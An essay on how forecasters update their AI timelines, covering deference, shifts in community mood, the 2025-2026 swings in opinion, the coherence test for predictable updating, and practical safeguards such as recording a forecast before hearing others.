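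People can also defer without noticing. Emrik, a commenter, pointed out that when somebody gives technical reasons for thinking AI is a certain number of years away, listeners may believe they have weighed the reasons when they mostly adopted the conclusion because of who gave it. Emrik added that the reasons are usually filtered, since the speaker may not know the counterarguments or may leave them out. Listeners can check for this by imagining they learned that the technical reasons were wrong. If their forecast wouldn't move back, they were relying on the speaker.

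Forecasters can also move away from someone's view by reflex. Another commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which people hear a sceptic such as Gary Marcus doubt that current methods can lead to AGI and become *more* confident that it is near. Even if Marcus's doubts deserve little weight, they are not evidence that AGI is near.

### Mood or evidence?

Some critics suspect that even prominent researchers' forecasts have followed the mood of their community. Cotra's 2020 report put transformative AI in the 2050s, and she later moved her forecast to an earlier date. In an online exchange with Alexander, a critic suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed the report's conclusion in advance, and that if one input had been different, others would have changed to keep the answer respectable. Cotra had written that her revision came mostly from thinking and talking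 to people, and much less from events in the world. The critic saw no clear reason why such a revision should go in the same direction as the community's mood.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice about the most important input, how fast algorithms improve, because only one study of it existed at the time. The critic answered that her revision rested on about five other changes, so in 2020 she could already have forecast an earlier date. But the critic conceded that the theory is very hard to disprove, and that her revision came before the release of ChatGPT, when the mood changed most. Another commenter had repeatedly found that guesses about forecasters' motives are easy to justify but misleading.

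A forecaster's response when the people around them disagree is a better sign of whether they are following others than the direction of their revisions. Honest forecasters and followers will both revise in the same direction when the evidence changes, so direction alone can't distinguish them.

In early 2026, other forecasters told Ajeya Cotra that her 10 percent chance of automated AI research by the end of the year seemed a bit high. Some of them usually expect faster progress than she does, which made their opinion more informative. By 5 March, AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, and Claude Opus 4.6 had done far better on METR's tasks than she had expected. Cotra wrote that 10 percent now felt about right "again", which suggests that she had doubted it in between.

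Her March figure fits the view that the critics were right in January and the evidence then changed, so it doesn't show that she should have ignored them. If the new results doubled the odds, a January forecast of 5 percent should have risen to just under 10 by March, and one of 10 percent to about 18. The outcome at the end of the year won't settle whether the critics were right either. If AI research isn't automated by then, that will favour a forecast of 5 percent over one of 10 by a ratio of only 1.06 to 1.

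### Three swings in opinion

Many people moved their AI timelines earlier at the start of 2025, later in the second half of that year, and earlier again from December. In January 2026, Rob Wiblin (2026) tried to explain the first two shifts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* The third was already under way when he published it, and he later called the piece possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever put out. In July, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the evidence for the third shift in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* Some of the reasons he gave in the two pieces were new evidence when people acted on them, and others were not.

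| When | Dates moved | Reason | Was it new evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Earlier | "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, did much that older models couldn't | Yes |
| Early 2025 | Earlier | Company heads made confident statements, and AI 2027 got huge coverage | Very little |
| Late 2025 | Later | Training on maths and code didn't make models good at tasks such as booking a flight | Yes |
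| Late 2025 | Later | Much of the improvement came from longer thinking, which costs money with every question | Yes, but later analysis weakened it |
| Late 2025 | Later | GPT-5 seemed disappointing | No, it was on trend |
| Late 2025 | Later | Models don't keep learning on the job as people do | No, this was an old worry |
| From December 2025 | Earlier | AI agents could finish long programming projects | Yes |
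| 2026 | Earlier | AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had expected | Yes |
| 2026 | Earlier | Time horizons kept doubling about every four months | Only for people who had expected a slowdown |

Each swing was based partly on new evidence, but also on reasons that shouldn't have changed the mind of anyone who already knew the facts. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the faster pace it had reached in late 2024, so someone following only that index would have had little reason to change their mind.

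The argument about longer thinking shows why it matters to know the reason another forecaster changed their mind. In January Wiblin thought that AI might soon cost as much as the people it could replace. By July he had partly withdrawn this, because Redwood Research had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at around 3 percent of a person's even as the tasks got longer. Someone who had moved their date because of the cost argument could now move it back, but someone who had moved it only because Wiblin and others did would not know they had a reason to reconsider.

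The December change also shows that many people's reports can stem from one event. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, then tried newer ones two months later and wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin describes tens of thousands of programmers having a similar experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5. Their reports were good evidence that the model was useful, but for predicting when AGI will arrive, they amounted to a single observation that one model was surprisingly good.

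Wiblin's timeline shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026. He thought this was fairly typical of the people he reads, but their similar shifts add little support for his, since they were all responding to the same events and often to each other.

### Changes a forecaster can see coming

Reflexive changes are sometimes predictable, and a simple test can catch them in advance. If a person's probabilities are coherent, the one they hold today equals the average of those they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is:

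$$p_{\text{today}} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{tomorrow}}\,]$$

Suppose someone gives automated AI research a 20 percent chance by 2028 but is 90 percent sure they will raise it to 30 percent next month. Even if they would lower it to zero otherwise, their expected forecast next month is 0.9 × 30 = 27 percent, so they should already be at 27 percent or higher.

The test also limits how likely a rise can be. Someone whose probability is now *p* can coherently give at most a *p*/*q* chance that it will be *q* or higher on any chosen later date. If it is now 20 percent, the chance that it will be at least 30 percent on that date is at most two-thirds. Greenblatt planned to raise his probability of powerful AI from 6 to 15 percent if a certain milestone arrived on time, so he could coherently give the milestone at most a 40 percent chance of doing so.

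The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explored this test in a 2023 essay on predictable updating. He points out that a person can reasonably predict the direction of their next change in belief, contrary to a common misunderstanding. Someone who is 99 percent sure who won an election can be 99 percent sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them certain. The likely small rise in confidence is balanced by a 1 percent chance of a very large fall.

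In another of his examples, a boat is heading down a river. There is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead, and if there is one, a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign that says so. There is therefore an 80 percent chance that they will see no sign and should raise their estimate to 10 percent. Similarly, a person who thinks AGI is likely soon and probably safe can expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches. But passengers who jump to 50 percent when no sign appears have made a mistake, either then or in their original estimate.

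Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Together these implied that, once such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8 percent. When he imagined being in that situation, he expected to be much more worried, so 5 percent was too low. He blames a gut sense that distant things are unreal. He had expected language models to improve quickly, and part of him was still surprised when they did. This is another explanation for forecasts that move with the public mood. A new model can make an old argument feel real to many people at once, even if none of them is copying the others.

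Carlsmith argues that someone who expects the next model to be impressive, and expects to shorten their timelines when they see it, should shorten them now. He makes an exception for reactions people have reason to distrust, such as the fear that someone with a flying phobia will feel on the plane. The exception also applies to reflexive updating. A forecaster who expects to get caught up in next month's excitement should plan to resist it, and has no reason to change their forecast today.

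Repeated swings in a forecast are harder to defend than a single one. A commenter on *Predictable Updating About AI Risk* calculated that someone with coherent beliefs who puts an outcome at 20 percent should give less than a half-percent chance to their estimate rising to 30 percent and falling back to 20 ten times in a row. A forecaster who regularly alternates between short and long timelines is probably responding to something other than evidence.

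### When a date moves because time has passed

The coherence test applies to probabilities but not to median dates. In the invented year-by-year forecast given earlier, the median moved from 2032 to 2034 only because 2028 had ended without the milestone, yet the probabilities still pass the test. The forecast gave the milestone a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The forecaster can say in advance that there is an 80 percent chance this figure will fall to 25 percent because 2028 ends without the milestone. But there is also a 20 percent chance that the milestone arrives by then and the figure rises to 100 percent, so the expected figure is still 40 percent (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40).

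A forecaster can see how much of a change is drift by working out where their old distribution would now put the median. If that gives 2034 and they now say 2037, they need a reason for the extra three years. They also need a reason if they still say 2032, because that means they now expect faster progress than before.

This gives a rough way to judge the 2025 swing. The Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in that year, a change of 28 months. If AGI had the same chance of arriving in every year that began without it, a year without AGI would make the median exactly 12 months later. The other 16 months would then be due to new evidence and mood. That remainder would be larger if forecasters had thought AGI less likely in 2025 than in later years.

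### Safeguards

The best protection against a cascade is to write down a forecast before reading anyone else's. A person who has already heard "2030" can't easily work out what they would have said without it. A group can have everyone submit a number before the discussion starts, so that the first speaker doesn't set the answer for the rest.

A forecaster should also record the reason for each change, and keep new evidence separate from the passage of time, corrected mistakes and other people's opinions. An entry might read:

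> 6 March: I raised my probability of automated AI research by December from 8 to 10 percent. The new model solved 14 of 19 long tasks at least once, and I had expected about eight. Two colleagues have also raised their estimates, but both cite this result, so I have not counted their changes as further evidence.

If METR later finds an error in those results, the forecaster will know which change to reverse and by how much.

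When someone else's forecast moves, it helps to ask what they saw that they hadn't expected. They may name a result that anyone can read, or admit that they have only changed the definition of the milestone. Someone who works at an AI company may be unable to explain their change, but it is still some evidence. Often, though, the answer will be that a third person moved first. That person should then be asked the same question, and a forecaster who has already taken that person's view into account should leave their own forecast where it is.
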